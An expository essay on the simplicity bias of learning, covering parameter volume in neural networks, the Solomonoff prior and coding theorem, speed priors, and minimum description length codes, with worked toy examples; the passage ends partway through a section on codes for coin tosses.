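# Why simpler solutions get more weight in learning: parameter volume, minimum description length and the Solomonoff prior

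## The claim and the terms needed to state it

In machine learning, a programmer chooses a model, which is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, and a training procedure sets those numbers until the formula's outputs match a set of examples. In a neural network, the parameters are mainly weights on the connections between simple units, and there are often many more parameters than examples. Countless settings of the parameters then match the examples perfectly but give different outputs for other inputs. Yet training tends to find a setting that also gives correct outputs for new inputs.

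A common explanation for why learning favors simple functions is that more parameter settings produce them. They therefore have more probability before the data arrive, and they keep the larger share among the functions that fit the data. Two older theories also favor simplicity. Under the minimum description length principle, a statistician chooses the model that gives the shortest total code for the model and the data together. Solomonoff induction weights a string by the probability that a computer reading random bits will print it. Whether these three accounts are equivalent, and whether standard network training follows any of them, are separate questions.

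### Why fitting the data is not enough

Training error is the share of the training examples that a model gets wrong. Test error is the share it gets wrong on examples not used in training, and a model generalises when its test error is low. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, study networks that take seven binary inputs and give one binary output. Seven bits make 128 different inputs, so a function here is a list of 128 output bits, and there are 2¹²⁸ such lists. Training on 64 of the inputs leaves the other 64 outputs undetermined, so 2⁶⁴ functions, about 2 × 10¹⁹, have zero training error. A learner that picks one of these at random does no better than chance on the unseen inputs, on average. The trained networks did far better than chance when the target function was simple, but poorly when it was very complex.

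Experiments show that networks can express functions that fit the training data but generalise badly. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) starts from a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of an image dataset with random ones. Standard networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, and the same networks generalised well when trained on the true labels. Skalse (2023), in the post *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, describes a variant that keeps the true labels on the training images, puts random labels on the test images, and trains a network on both sets together. Networks can often fit both. The resulting parameter setting has no training error but is useless for predicting the true labels of the test images. Such settings therefore exist, but ordinary training somehow ends elsewhere.

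*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) points out that much simpler models behave the same way. One example is a high-order polynomial with a penalty on each coefficient that grows with the order of its term. If the data lie on a straight line, the fit is a straight line, although the polynomial could pass through the same points in many other ways. The penalty gives a flexible model a mild preference for simple solutions. The plain networks in the random-label experiments have no such explicit penalty, which leaves the question of where their preference comes from.

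### From parameters to functions

The answer examined here starts with the parameter-function map, which takes each setting of a model's parameters to the function the model then computes. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) uses this term. Many settings can give the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units of a network, along with their weights, leaves every output unchanged.

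A prior is a probability distribution over settings before any data arrive. For a network, the natural choice is the distribution used to pick the random initial settings for training. The map from settings to functions turns this into a prior over functions, in which the probability P(f) of a function f is the total probability of all the settings that give f. This total is the function's volume, meaning its share of parameter space as measured by the prior. When a function is a finite list of class labels, a small change in the weights usually doesn't change the list, so the function fills a region of positive volume. When outputs are continuous, the settings that match a function exactly can have zero volume, so the definition has to count settings that match it within some tolerance.

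The likelihood of a function is the probability it gives to the observed data. If the labels contain no errors, this is 1 for a function that matches every training example and 0 for any other. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability of each function after seeing the data S:

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S) if f matches every example in S, and 0 otherwise.

Here P(S) is the total volume of all the functions that match. The rule removes the functions that don't match and rescales the rest, leaving the ratio between any two remaining functions unchanged. So any preference the posterior has among perfectly fitting functions was already in the prior.

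Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, does not compute any of these probabilities. It starts from one random setting of the parameters, measures the loss (a smooth score of how wrong the outputs are) on a small random batch of examples, adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the loss, and repeats. Any link between SGD and volume therefore has to be established.

Kolmogorov complexity measures simplicity by program length. A program is a finite string of bits that a machine reads as instructions, and a universal machine is one that can imitate every other machine when given the right program. For a chosen universal machine, the Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the machine produce the object. A string of a million zeros has a small K because a short loop can print it. A sequence of a million coin flips almost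 certainly has a K of about a million, because most such sequences have no program much shorter than the sequence itself.

Between any two machines, K differs by at most a constant, the length of the program that lets one imitate the other. But Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, stresses that this holds for two machines fixed beforehand. If the string is given first and the machines can be chosen freely afterwards, the gap between the two values of K can be arbitrarily large. K is also uncomputable, so experimenters use stand-ins such as the length of a compressed file.

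### A model with four bits

A model small enough to check by hand illustrates all of this. It has four one-bit parameters, s, a, b and c, and three possible inputs. If s = 0, the output is 0 on every input, whatever a, b and c are. If s = 1, the outputs on the three inputs are a, b and c. The prior gives each of the 16 settings the same probability.

All eight possible tables of three outputs can be produced, because when s = 1 the outputs are a, b and c. However, the volumes are very unequal. The all-zero function has nine settings, the eight with s = 0 and the one with s = 1 and a = b = c = 0. Each of the other seven functions has exactly one.

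| Outputs on the three inputs | Settings before data | After a 0 on the first input | After a 0 on the second as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 9 of 16 | 9 of 12 | 9 of 10 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 of 16 | 1 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 of 16 | 1 of 12 | none |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 of 16 | 1 of 12 | none |
| each of the four that start with 1 | 1 of 16 | none | none |

Suppose the label of the first input is 0. This rules out the four functions that start with 1, which account for four settings. Of the 12 settings left, nine give the all-zero function, so its posterior probability is 3/4. Ten of the 12 output 0 on the second input. If that label is also 0, that rules out the other two settings, and nine of the remaining ten give the all-zero function. Someone who began with equal probability on each of the eight functions would still have even odds on the third output after two zeros. The difference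 comes from how many parameter settings give each function, as the model has no explicit penalty on complexity.

The advantage disappears if the first label is 1. That label rules out the all-zero function and leaves four functions with one setting each, so the label for each of the other two inputs is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

We can read the volumes as code lengths. Specifying the all-zero function takes one bit, s = 0, because the other three bits then have no effect. Specifying 0, 1, 1 takes all four. Bits that have no effect increase the number of settings that give a function, and they can be left out of its description. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) notes the same effect among computer programs. Suppose the programs are all the bit strings of some fixed length, each equally probable. If the first k bits already settle what a program does, the rest can be anything, so about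 2⁻ᵏ of all the strings produce that behaviour. Short programs therefore get exponentially more weight, even though the prior is uniform over the strings.

Suppose s = 0 gives the table 1, 0, 1 instead of 0, 0, 0, and the rest of the model stays the same. The function 1, 0, 1 now has nine settings, the eight with s = 0 and the one that spells it out, while the all-zero function has only one. Labeling the first input 1 leaves 12 settings, nine of which give 1, 0, 1. Also labeling the second input 0 leaves ten, including the same nine. If the first input is labeled 0 instead, four settings remain, and one of them gives the all-zero function. The number of parameters and the amount of redundancy are the same as before.

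A function's weight therefore depends on how much redundancy the parameterisation gives it, and simpler functions get more weight only if they have more redundant parameters. Skalse makes this point in general: one can build learning machines in which the simple functions have more redundant parameters, and others in which the complex functions do. A three-bit table is too short for K to settle which function is "really" simple, because some universal machine prints 1, 0, 1 on a one-bit program. But the same construction works with a table of a million entries, where s = 0 could produce either a million zeros or one fixed, patternless million-bit string.

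Real networks seem to be built more like the original model than the altered one. A commenter on the post *My criticism of singular learning theory* gives the example of a network whose output is a chain of straight segments. When two neighbouring segments lie on the same line, the joint between them can slide along it without changing the output, so a function with fewer bends leaves more parameters free to vary. A unit whose outgoing weight is close to zero works much like the switch s, since its incoming weights can take almost any values. These are good reasons to expect a bias towards functions that a smaller network could compute, but whether those functions also have a small K is a separate question.

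### Three claims

The explanation from volume needs three claims, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

One claim is that simple functions have more parameter volume. This depends only on the parameter-function map and the prior, so a researcher can test it without training by sampling parameter settings at random and counting how often each function appears. The claim is true of the original four-bit model but not the altered one. Skalse holds that a strong form is true of neural networks, with a function's volume falling roughly exponentially as its complexity increases.

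The claim that volume measures description length is a separate one. In a weak sense it is true of every model. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) observe in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that any prior amounts to a preference for simplicity in some language, because one can always design a code that gives the most probable objects the shortest names. In the altered model, that code uses one bit for 1, 0, 1 and four bits for 0, 0, 0. The claim has content only if someone fixes the language before looking at the volumes, say as programs on an ordinary universal machine, and the lengths in that language then match the lengths implied by the volumes. Bushnaq doubts that they match for every architecture. On a loose definition, a family of polynomials is a "neural network", and a uniform distribution over polynomials probably looks little like a uniform distribution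 over programs.

The remaining claim is that SGD finds each function with probability proportional to its volume. Valle Pérez and colleagues state this as an informal assumption, that SGD "samples the zero-error region close to uniformly". The baseline is guess-and-check, which draws parameter settings from the prior until one fits all the training data. If the data are error-free, guess-and-check finds each function with exactly its posterior probability.

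Parameter volumes alone do not guarantee that a training method will behave like guess-and-check. SGD cannot run on bits because they cannot change by small amounts, but simpler methods show the problem. In the original model, with a 0 on the first input as the only example, 12 of the 16 settings already fit. The other four have s = 1 and a = 1. A method that starts from a random setting and repairs these four by flipping a ends at the all-zero function from ten of the 16 starting points, or 62.5 per cent. If it flips s instead, it ends there from 13 of them, or about 81 per cent. With the same map, prior and data, guess-and-check ends there 75 per cent of the time.

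The volume hypothesis is that, among parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well occupy most of the volume. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that the hypothesis fails for matrix factorisation, a simplified kind of network that builds a matrix as a product of several others, when the network is wide compared with its depth. In that case, gradient descent generalises but a randomly chosen setting that fits the data does not, so gradient descent cannot be picking solutions by volume. The hypothesis provably holds when the network is deep compared with its width.

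### Simple and general

If all three claims were true of some network, they would explain why its training ends at simple functions, but not why those functions are right about new data. Simplicity is a property of a function relative to a language, but whether the function generalises depends on the data it will meet. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) raises this as an objection to volume as a basic explanation, because a training set alone does not settle which functions generalise well, whereas the prior over functions is a definite feature of the learning set-up.

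In the four-bit model, a preference for simpler solutions can lead to wrong predictions. Suppose the true table is 0, 1, 1. After the first label, ten of the 12 remaining settings predict 0 on the second input, and ten predict 0 on the third. Both predictions are wrong, whereas random guesses would be right half the time on average. Any preference leads to errors on some targets, since no learner beats the others on average over all possible targets. This also happens in practical architectures. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites work on Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, in which researchers used the strength of the Transformers' simplicity bias to construct noisy datasets that they fail to learn from.

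We could close the gap by showing that the functions people want to learn are mostly simple, and simple in the same language that the architecture favours. Mingard and colleagues include a premise like this in their explanation, which relies on structured data as much as on the network's bias. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that the explanation depends mostly on this premise, and that calling the bias "Occam's razor" makes it look better supported than it is.

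## Proofs about programs: the Solomonoff prior

In the four-bit model, the all-zero function holds most of the weight because one bit is enough to specify it and the other three are free. Mathematicians studied the same effect in computer programs decades before anyone looked for it in neural networks. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) treated learning as extrapolating a long sequence of symbols. One of his proposals gives each sequence a prior probability that depends on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal machine print it. The paper contained few rigorous results. Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, made the idea rigorous in his 1971 dissertation, published in English as *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (Levin, 2010).

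### Random bits as programs

The construction uses a monotone machine, a computer that cannot change its output once written. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) defines it as a machine that reads an input tape and writes an output tape, each in one direction only, and calculates on separate work tapes. All the tapes hold only 0s and 1s. Since the input has no blank symbol to mark where a program ends, the bits the machine has already read must determine whether it reads more.

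A universal monotone machine can simulate any monotone machine T. Each T has a code, a fixed string of bits, and when the input starts with this code, the universal machine processes the remaining bits as T would. The Solomonoff prior M(z) is the probability that the output of a chosen universal machine begins with the string z when every bit of its input is set by a fair coin flip.

To calculate this probability, call a string p a minimal program for z if the machine has read exactly p at the moment it writes the last bit of z. No minimal program for z can be the beginning of another, because the machine would already have written z before it read the extra bits. A random tape therefore starts with at most one of them. It starts with a particular p of length ℓ(p) with probability 2^(−ℓ(p)), so the probabilities add up:

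M(z) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all minimal programs p for z.

A very small monotone machine illustrates the sum. If its first input bit is 0, it prints zeros forever. If the first bit is 1, it copies the rest of the input to the output. The string 000 has two minimal programs, 0 and 1000, so its probability is 1/2 + 1/16 = 9/16. The string 011 has only one, 1011, so its probability is 1/16. These probabilities equal the volumes in the four-bit model, where s corresponds to the first input bit. This machine can only print zeros or copy, whereas M is defined using a universal machine, which can run any program.

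A prior over sequences also gives predictions. *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (Solomonoff, 2013, much of it from a 1984 workshop) defines the probability that a 1 follows the string x as M(x1) divided by M(x0) + M(x1). On the small machine, the chance of a third zero after two zeros is 9/10, as in the four-bit model. After 20 zeros, the chance of a 1 is about one in two million, because the machine can print 20 zeros followed by a 1 only by copying the sequence.

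M is much less certain. Levin proves that after n zeros the probability of a 1 is typically about 1/n, to within a factor that grows like the square of log n. A program that prints n zeros and then a 1 has to encode n, which takes about log₂ n bits for most n, and a program of that length has weight about 1/n. If n has a much shorter description, as 2¹⁰⁰⁰ does, the probability is far higher than 1/n. Levin warns against applying the figure to everyday questions. Ten thousand years of sunrises would imply a chance of about 1 in 3,650,000 that the Sun fails to rise tomorrow only if we knew nothing else about the Sun.

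M(x0) and M(x1) add up to less than M(x), because some programs print x and then halt or run forever without printing more. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011) notes that this happens for every string x. M is therefore called a semimeasure, meaning a probability distribution that may lose some probability at each step. Solomonoff's division rescales the probabilities that the next bit is 0 or 1 so that they add up to 1.

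### The weight of free bits

There are 1,048,576 ways to fill the first 20 bits of the tape. Suppose a 5-bit program at the start determines everything the machine prints. The other 15 bits can be anything, so 32,768 of the tapes, or 1 in 32, run this program. A 12-bit program leaves 8 bits free, so 256 tapes run it, or 1 in 4,096. The shorter program has 128 times as much weight, even though every tape is equally probable.

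As in the four-bit model, there is no explicit penalty. The share of tapes that produce an output is the discrete counterpart of parameter volume.

This advantage applies to individual programs. There are 4,096 strings of 12 bits and only 32 strings of 5 bits, so the 12-bit programs together can have as much weight as the 5-bit ones. A random tape may well start with a long program, though any particular long program is unlikely.

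The argument needs self-delimiting programs, meaning that the machine can tell from a program's own bits where it ends. If the machine received finite files and could detect where they ended, every file of every length would be a separate program. No uniform distribution exists over infinitely many files, so we would have to choose how the weight falls with length. Scholarpedia's *Algorithmic probability* makes the related point that the sum over programs is a probability only because the machine has no end-of-input marker. Bushnaq's uniform prior over programs of one fixed length needs no infinite tape.

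The fair coin is also a choice. A theorem by Sterkenburg shows that a biased coin, or any other computable source of random bits that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability, leads to the same set of priors. Every Solomonoff prior that comes from a fair coin and one universal machine also comes from the biased coin and some other universal machine. These priors can also be written as weighted averages of simpler ones, without mentioning program length, which matters for whether they can justify Occam's razor.

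### Probability and the shortest program

A string can have many programs, so its weight could in principle come mostly from a huge number of long ones. For one kind of machine, a theorem rules this out. A prefix machine also reads self-delimiting programs, but it prints a finite string and halts. Let m(x) be the probability that a universal prefix machine, fed random bits, prints exactly x and halts, and let K(x) be the length of its shortest program for x. The coding theorem, which *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* credits to Levin, with independent work by Chaitin, states that these two quantities carry the same information up to a constant. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) writes it as

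c₁ · 2^(−K(x)) ≤ m(x) ≤ c₂ · 2^(−K(x)),

where c₁ and c₂ depend on the machine but not on x.

The left-hand inequality is immediate, since the shortest program is one of those that contribute to m(x). The right-hand one takes more work, because we have to show that any string with a large m(x) also has a short program:

1. Run all programs in parallel. For each string, keep a running total of the weight of the programs that have printed it and halted.
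2. Whenever the total for x first exceeds 2⁻ᵏ for some whole number k, reserve a codeword of k + 1 bits for x.
3. If k₀ is the smallest such k, the codewords for x have a combined weight of at most 2^(−(k₀+1)) + 2^(−(k₀+2)) + … = 2^(−k₀), which is less than m(x).
4. The values m(x) add up to at most 1 over all strings. By a standard result about codes, Kraft's inequality, there is room for all the codewords without any of them being the beginning of another.
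5. A fixed decoding program can repeat steps 1 and 2 until it reaches a given codeword, and then print the string that the codeword stands for.

The shortest codeword for x has at most −log₂ m(x) + 2 bits. Adding the decoder's fixed length gives an upper bound on K(x), which is the right-hand inequality.

The theorem also limits how many programs a string can have. If the shortest program for x has 12 bits, x can have at most 256 · c₂ programs of 20 bits. The shortest program therefore accounts for at least a fixed fraction of the string's total weight. That total is close enough to 2^(−K(x)) that *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* defines the universal distribution as 2^(−K(x)).

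For monotone machines the match is looser. Let Km(x) be the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x. Levin conjectured that M(x) would again equal 2^(−Km(x)) up to a constant factor, but Gács proved that it doesn't. *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity* collects the known results. The difference between Km(x) and −log₂ M(x) can grow without limit, but it never exceeds 2 log₂ Km(x) plus a constant. When the shortest program has 1,000 bits, the difference is at most about 20 bits plus the constant. For a sequence typical of a computable distribution, the difference stays below a fixed number however long the sequence gets. So weight still falls roughly exponentially with program length, and the correction is small relative to the length of a long program.

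K(x) can differ from −log₂ M(x) by more. A monotone machine can produce a million zeros with a short program that prints zeros forever, since the output only has to begin with x to count towards M(x). A prefix machine has to stop after exactly a million, so its program must contain that number. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) states that, up to constants, K(x) is at least −log₂ M(x) and exceeds it by at most the Kolmogorov complexity of the string's length. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* reports that, because of this difference, m(x) becomes a vanishing fraction of M(x) along every infinite sequence.

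### A limit on the extra loss

We can measure predictions by log loss. If a predictor gave probability q to the bit that came next, its loss on that bit is −log₂ q bits. The loss is zero if the predictor was certain and right, 1 bit if it gave even odds, and about 10 bits if it gave the bit a one-in-a-thousand chance. Its total loss on a sequence x is −log₂ of the probability it gave to x as a whole.

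Now take several predictors ν₁, ν₂ and so on, give them positive weights w₁, w₂ and so on that add up to at most 1, and let ξ be the weighted average of the probabilities they assign to whole sequences. For any member i of this mixture:

ξ(x) = Σ wⱼ νⱼ(x) ≥ wᵢ νᵢ(x),

so −log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ νᵢ(x) + log₂(1/wᵢ).

The mixture's extra loss relative to any member, called its regret, is at most minus the log of that member's weight. For example, a predictor with a weight of 1/1,024 can beat the mixture by at most 10 bits in total on any sequence. The proof requires no assumption about where the sequence came from.

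The small machine is a mixture of this kind. It puts half its weight on a predictor that gives zeros probability 1 and half on one that always gives even odds. On 000, the mixture has a log loss of 0.83 bits, and the all-zeros predictor has none. On 011, the mixture has a log loss of 4 bits, against 3 for the even-odds predictor. The preference for zeros led to wrong predictions on that table, but it adds only one bit to the total log loss compared with the even-odds predictor, however long the sequence continues.

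M satisfies the same inequality for a far larger class. If the code for a machine T is c bits long, the random tape starts with that code with probability 2^(−c). The universal machine then turns the remaining random bits into output exactly as T would, so M(x) is at least 2^(−c) times the probability that T, fed random bits, prints an output beginning with x. This property is called dominance. Every computable probability distribution over sequences is the output distribution of some T, so M's total log loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most the length of a program for that predictor. If a b-bit program prints the sequence with certainty, M's total log loss is at most b bits, so M can give the correct next bit a probability of one half or less at most b times, even if the sequence never ends.

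The same reasoning covers random data. Suppose the bits come from a distribution P that a b-bit program describes. Solomonoff states that the expected total of the squared differences between M's predictions and the true probabilities is less than b ln √2, or about 0.35b. This follows from the regret bound. The expected extra log loss over the whole sequence is at most b bits, which is b ln 2 in natural units, and the expected extra loss at each step is at least twice the squared difference between the two probabilities. Dividing by two gives b ln √2. For a 1,000-bit program, the expected total is less than 347. Each prediction that is off by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the total, so M is expected to make fewer than 35,000 such errors over an endless sequence.

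Solomonoff contrasts this with ordinary statistical models, where the total error grows with the logarithm of the amount of data. Their parameters are real numbers, which can take infinitely many bits to specify exactly, whereas P has a finite program.

The bound limits the total error but not when the errors occur. If the shortest description of the data source is a billion bits long, M may predict badly for a very long time.

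Machine learning usually deals with inputs and labels instead of a single sequence, and Bushnaq adapts the proof to that case. The learner starts with a uniform prior over programs of T bits, each of which takes an input and gives a probability for its label. If the process that generates the labels has a description of C bits, with C no larger than T, the learner's expected total log loss exceeds the unavoidable loss from randomness in the labels by at most C bits. The inputs can come from anywhere, so the bound still holds if they change halfway through, for example from outdoor photographs to indoor ones. However, the bound only limits the total, so a learner with little excess loss on the outdoor photographs can still incur the rest of the C bits when the indoor ones arrive.

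### The choice of machine

M depends on the choice of universal machine, but dominance limits the difference this choice can make. Let U and V be two universal machines. If c bits of code make U imitate V, then U's prior gives every string at least 2^(−c) times the probability that V's prior gives it. The same holds with U and V swapped, using the length of the code that makes V imitate U. The two priors therefore agree up to a constant factor, just as the two machines' versions of K agree up to a constant number of bits by the invariance theorem. For two machines fixed in advance, the difference in loss per bit shrinks towards zero as the sequence grows.

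For a short sequence, the constant can be larger than any relevant difference in complexity. Suppose translating between the machines takes 500 bits of code. Over a billion bits of data, a 500-bit difference in total loss is negligible. But the example functions in Ebtekar and colleagues' paper and the functions in Mingard and colleagues' experiments are short tables. A table of 128 output bits always has a program that lists it, so on any ordinary machine the complexities of all such tables lie within a range not much wider than 128 bits. A constant of 500 bits is enough to reverse the order of any two of them.

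We can build a universal machine to favour any table we like. If the first input bit is 0, the machine prints the chosen table. If it is 1, the machine passes the rest of the input to an ordinary universal machine. Every ordinary program still works and is only one bit longer, but the prior gives the chosen table a probability of at least one half. The altered four-bit model works the same way. Ebtekar and colleagues cite the more general result that a Solomonoff prior can have practically any distribution on sequences of any given finite length.

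Although any two Solomonoff priors agree up to a constant factor, Sterkenburg points out that there are infinite sequences on which their predictions never converge to each other. If the data come from a computable distribution, such sequences have probability 0, because both priors' predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

Bushnaq expects the constant to be small for most pairs of machines that people would consider using. Ebtekar and colleagues instead give the machine a second input tape containing all the information the learner already has, such as existing programming languages and datasets. Using a language on that tape adds little to a program's length, because the program only needs to point to it. They prove that, up to a constant, another predictor can beat this version of M by no more than the amount of information about the data that its code contains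 and the tape lacks. A predictor with a long list of random numbers in its code has a very long description, but the list gives it no advantage unless it happens to be related to the data. The result replaces an arbitrary choice of language with the learner's background knowledge, although the constant still depends on the underlying machine.

### No computable predictor is universal

No computable learner can match every computable predictor up to a constant. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument of this kind in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a formal method of induction. Sterkenburg gives a short version.

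Suppose that p is a computable predictor. We can build a sequence one bit at a time by computing the probabilities that p gives to 0 and 1 at each step and choosing a bit whose probability is at most one half. Such a bit always exists because the two probabilities add up to at most 1. This procedure is a program, so the sequence is computable, and another computable predictor gives every bit probability 1. That predictor has no loss, while p has a log loss of at least one bit at every step, so p's regret after n steps is at least n bits. No constant bounds this regret for all n, so p is not universal.

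For example, one rule estimates the probability of a 1 as (number of ones so far + 1) / (number of bits so far + 2). The estimate starts at one half, and we break the tie by choosing 0. It then falls to one third, so we choose 1. That brings it back to one half and the pattern repeats, so the sequence that defeats this rule is 010101…, which almost anyone would recognise after a few bits. We could average the rule with a predictor that expects alternation, but the average is also computable, so the same procedure produces another sequence that defeats it.

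This also explains why Levin used semimeasures. A mixture over all computable distributions would be universal, but no program can list exactly those distributions, because some programs that seem to define one eventually stop giving output, and no general method can tell which. Levin included these programs too. The resulting larger class consists of the semimeasures that a program can approximate from below, and a program can list them all. One member of this class, M, dominates all the others. Levin notes that the class of computable distributions has no such member.

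In principle, we can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−ℓ(p)) whenever a minimal program p produces x. The estimate never decreases and converges to M(x), but we never know how far below M(x) it still is. A prediction is a ratio of two such values. Since both estimates keep rising, their ratio can move up and down, and a later estimate of the prediction may be worse than an earlier one. Quantities that can be approximated only in this weak sense are called limit-computable.

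Sterkenburg proves that M's predictions cannot even be approximated by estimates that rise towards them from below. If they could, a program could write ones until the estimated probability of another 1 exceeded one half, then write a 0, and repeat. The estimate would eventually exceed one half each time, because M's probability for another 1 approaches one on any computable sequence that ends in ones forever. The program would therefore write a computable sequence with infinitely many 0s, and M's probability for a 1 would exceed one half just before each of them. This contradicts the fact that M's predictions converge to the correct symbols on every computable sequence.

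Anyone using M would therefore have to decide when to stop improving the estimate. If a program makes that decision, the procedure is a computable predictor, and the diagonal argument gives a sequence it fails to predict. Every trained neural network that runs on a computer is also a computable predictor, so the same argument applies to it.

### Priors that count running time

M ignores how long a program runs, so a program that needs a trillion years counts as much as one of the same length that finishes at once. Levin's complexity measure Kt also counts running time. For each program that prints x, add its length in bits to the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps it runs. Kt(x) is the smallest such total. If a 30-bit program prints x in 2⁴⁰ steps, its total is 70. A 60-bit program that prints x in 32 steps has a lower total, 65, despite being longer. Unlike K, Kt is computable, because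 once some program has printed x, its total limits how many steps any program with a smaller total can run.

The measure Kt comes from a way of searching for solutions to problems. Solomonoff compares the search to a gambling house where each bet has its own price and its own chance of winning the same prize. To spend as little as possible before winning, a gambler should start with the bets that offer the best chance per dollar. Similarly, if a candidate solution has prior probability q and takes time t to test, the search should take candidates in increasing order of t/q. Because the testing times aren't known beforehand, the method sets a limit on t/q, tests everything within it, then doubles the limit and starts again. It finds any given solution in fewer than 2t/q steps. For a program of length ℓ with prior probability 2^(−ℓ), the logarithm of t/q is ℓ + log₂ t, the quantity that Kt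 minimises.

The speed prior, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002, applies the same idea to prediction. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) describes it as similar to Solomonoff's prior but accounting for running time. It gives low probability to strings that no program can produce efficiently. The paper also uses a simplified version, restricted to programs of a fixed length and limited running time. This version is practical to compute, but its values are not guaranteed to be close to those of the full speed prior.

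Penalizing programs for their running time makes the prior computable, but computing it still takes a long time. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, propose a variant that learns to predict data from any distribution that a program can estimate in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the data's length. Computing the variant takes doubly exponential time in general, and exponential time on sequences computable in polynomial time. They prove that Schmidhuber's original prior predicts all of these deterministic sequences, but they leave open how well it predicts random data. Neither prior is computable in polynomial time. The diagonal argument shows that no predictor can be if it predicts every sequence computable in polynomial time. If such a predictor ran in polynomial time, so would the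 procedure that builds a sequence it fails to predict.

Bushnaq sets fixed limits instead, which brings the theory closer to a neural network that does a set amount of computation for each input. Every program has T bits, may use only a certain amount of memory, and must stop after t steps. A weaker regret bound still holds. The learner's expected total loss is at most the loss of any program within the limits, plus that program's description length. If no program within the limits predicts the data well, this bound is high. The choice of machine also affects more than the constant. A second machine may need a constant factor more memory and a number of steps proportional to t log t to be sure of running the same programs, in addition to the bits for the translation code.

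## Proofs about codes: minimum description length and the Bayesian penalty for complexity

No program can compute the Solomonoff prior, so choosing between models by code length requires codes more limited than arbitrary programs. The minimum description length (MDL) principle uses codes whose lengths a computer can calculate, designed for a chosen family of models such as polynomials or coins of unknown bias. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald describes this as scaling down Solomonoff's approach until it can be applied. Jorma Rissanen introduced MDL in 1978. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) lists a 1968 paper on classification by Chris Wallace and David Boulton as a precursor.

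### Code lengths and probabilities

A code assigns each possible message a string of bits, called its codeword. In a prefix code, no codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver always knows where each one ends. If the codewords for a, b and c are 0, 10 and 11, the string 01011 can only mean a, b, c.

Kraft's inequality limits how short the codewords can be. If their lengths are ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on, then

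2^(−ℓ₁) + 2^(−ℓ₂) + … ≤ 1.

The reason is the same as for minimal programs on a random tape. A sequence of fair coin flips begins with a particular codeword of ℓ bits with probability 2^(−ℓ). It can begin with at most one codeword, so these probabilities add up to at most 1. In the example they add up to exactly 1, so no codeword can be added for a fourth message.

Conversely, any whole-number lengths that satisfy the inequality are the codeword lengths of some prefix code. To construct one, we take the lengths from shortest to longest and give each message the next free stretch of the interval from 0 to 1, with width 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of its codeword. All the earlier widths are multiples of this one, so the stretch consists of exactly the numbers whose binary digits begin with a particular string of ℓ bits, which we use as the codeword.

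It follows that every probability distribution P has a matching code, in which a message x takes −log₂ P(x) bits, rounded up. Conversely, every prefix code gives a distribution, with probability 2^(−ℓ) for a message of length ℓ, though the probabilities may sum to less than 1. Rounding adds less than one bit to a whole message, however long it is, so MDL uses −log₂ P(x) as the length.

The inequality also shows that most data cannot be compressed. Of the 2¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 bits, at most 2⁸⁰, or about one in a million, can have codewords of 80 bits or fewer. Someone can use the code for P without believing that P generated the data. If P did generate the data, no other code is shorter on average.

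### Four codes for 100 coin tosses

Suppose a sender wants to transmit the results of 100 coin tosses in order. A code for a fair coin uses 100 bits for every sequence. If a coin lands heads with probability θ, called its bias, a sequence with h heads has probability θʰ(1 − θ)¹⁰⁰⁻ʰ. For a sequence with 70 heads, a bias of 0.7 makes this probability highest, and the code for that bias uses 88.1 bits. But the receiver doesn't know the bias before the message arrives, so the sender has to use extra bits to make up for the missing information. Grünwald and Roos describe four standard ways to do this.

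The two-part code, which Rissanen used in 1978, first transmits a bias and then transmits the tosses using the code for that bias. Stating the exact number of heads in 100 tosses takes log₂ 101, or 6.7 bits, which is more precision than the data justify. Choosing from a list of nine biases, from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, takes only 3.2 bits. With 65 heads, rounding the bias to 0.6 makes the second part 0.8 bits longer but saves 3.5 bits on the first. With n tosses, the best spacing between the listed biases shrinks roughly as 1/√n, because n tosses determine the bias only to about that precision. The sender and receiver must agree on the list beforehand, or the sender could design a code that encodes the observed sequence in a single bit.

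The Bayesian mixture code averages the probability of the sequence over a prior on the bias. With a uniform prior from 0 to 1, the average is

P(x) = ∫ θʰ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʰ dθ = 1 / ((n + 1) · C(n, h)),

where C(n, h) is the number of ways to arrange h heads among n tosses. This gives every possible number of heads the same probability, and then every arrangement of them. For 100 tosses, the code takes 103.0 bits for 50 heads, 100.1 for 60 and 91.3 for 70.

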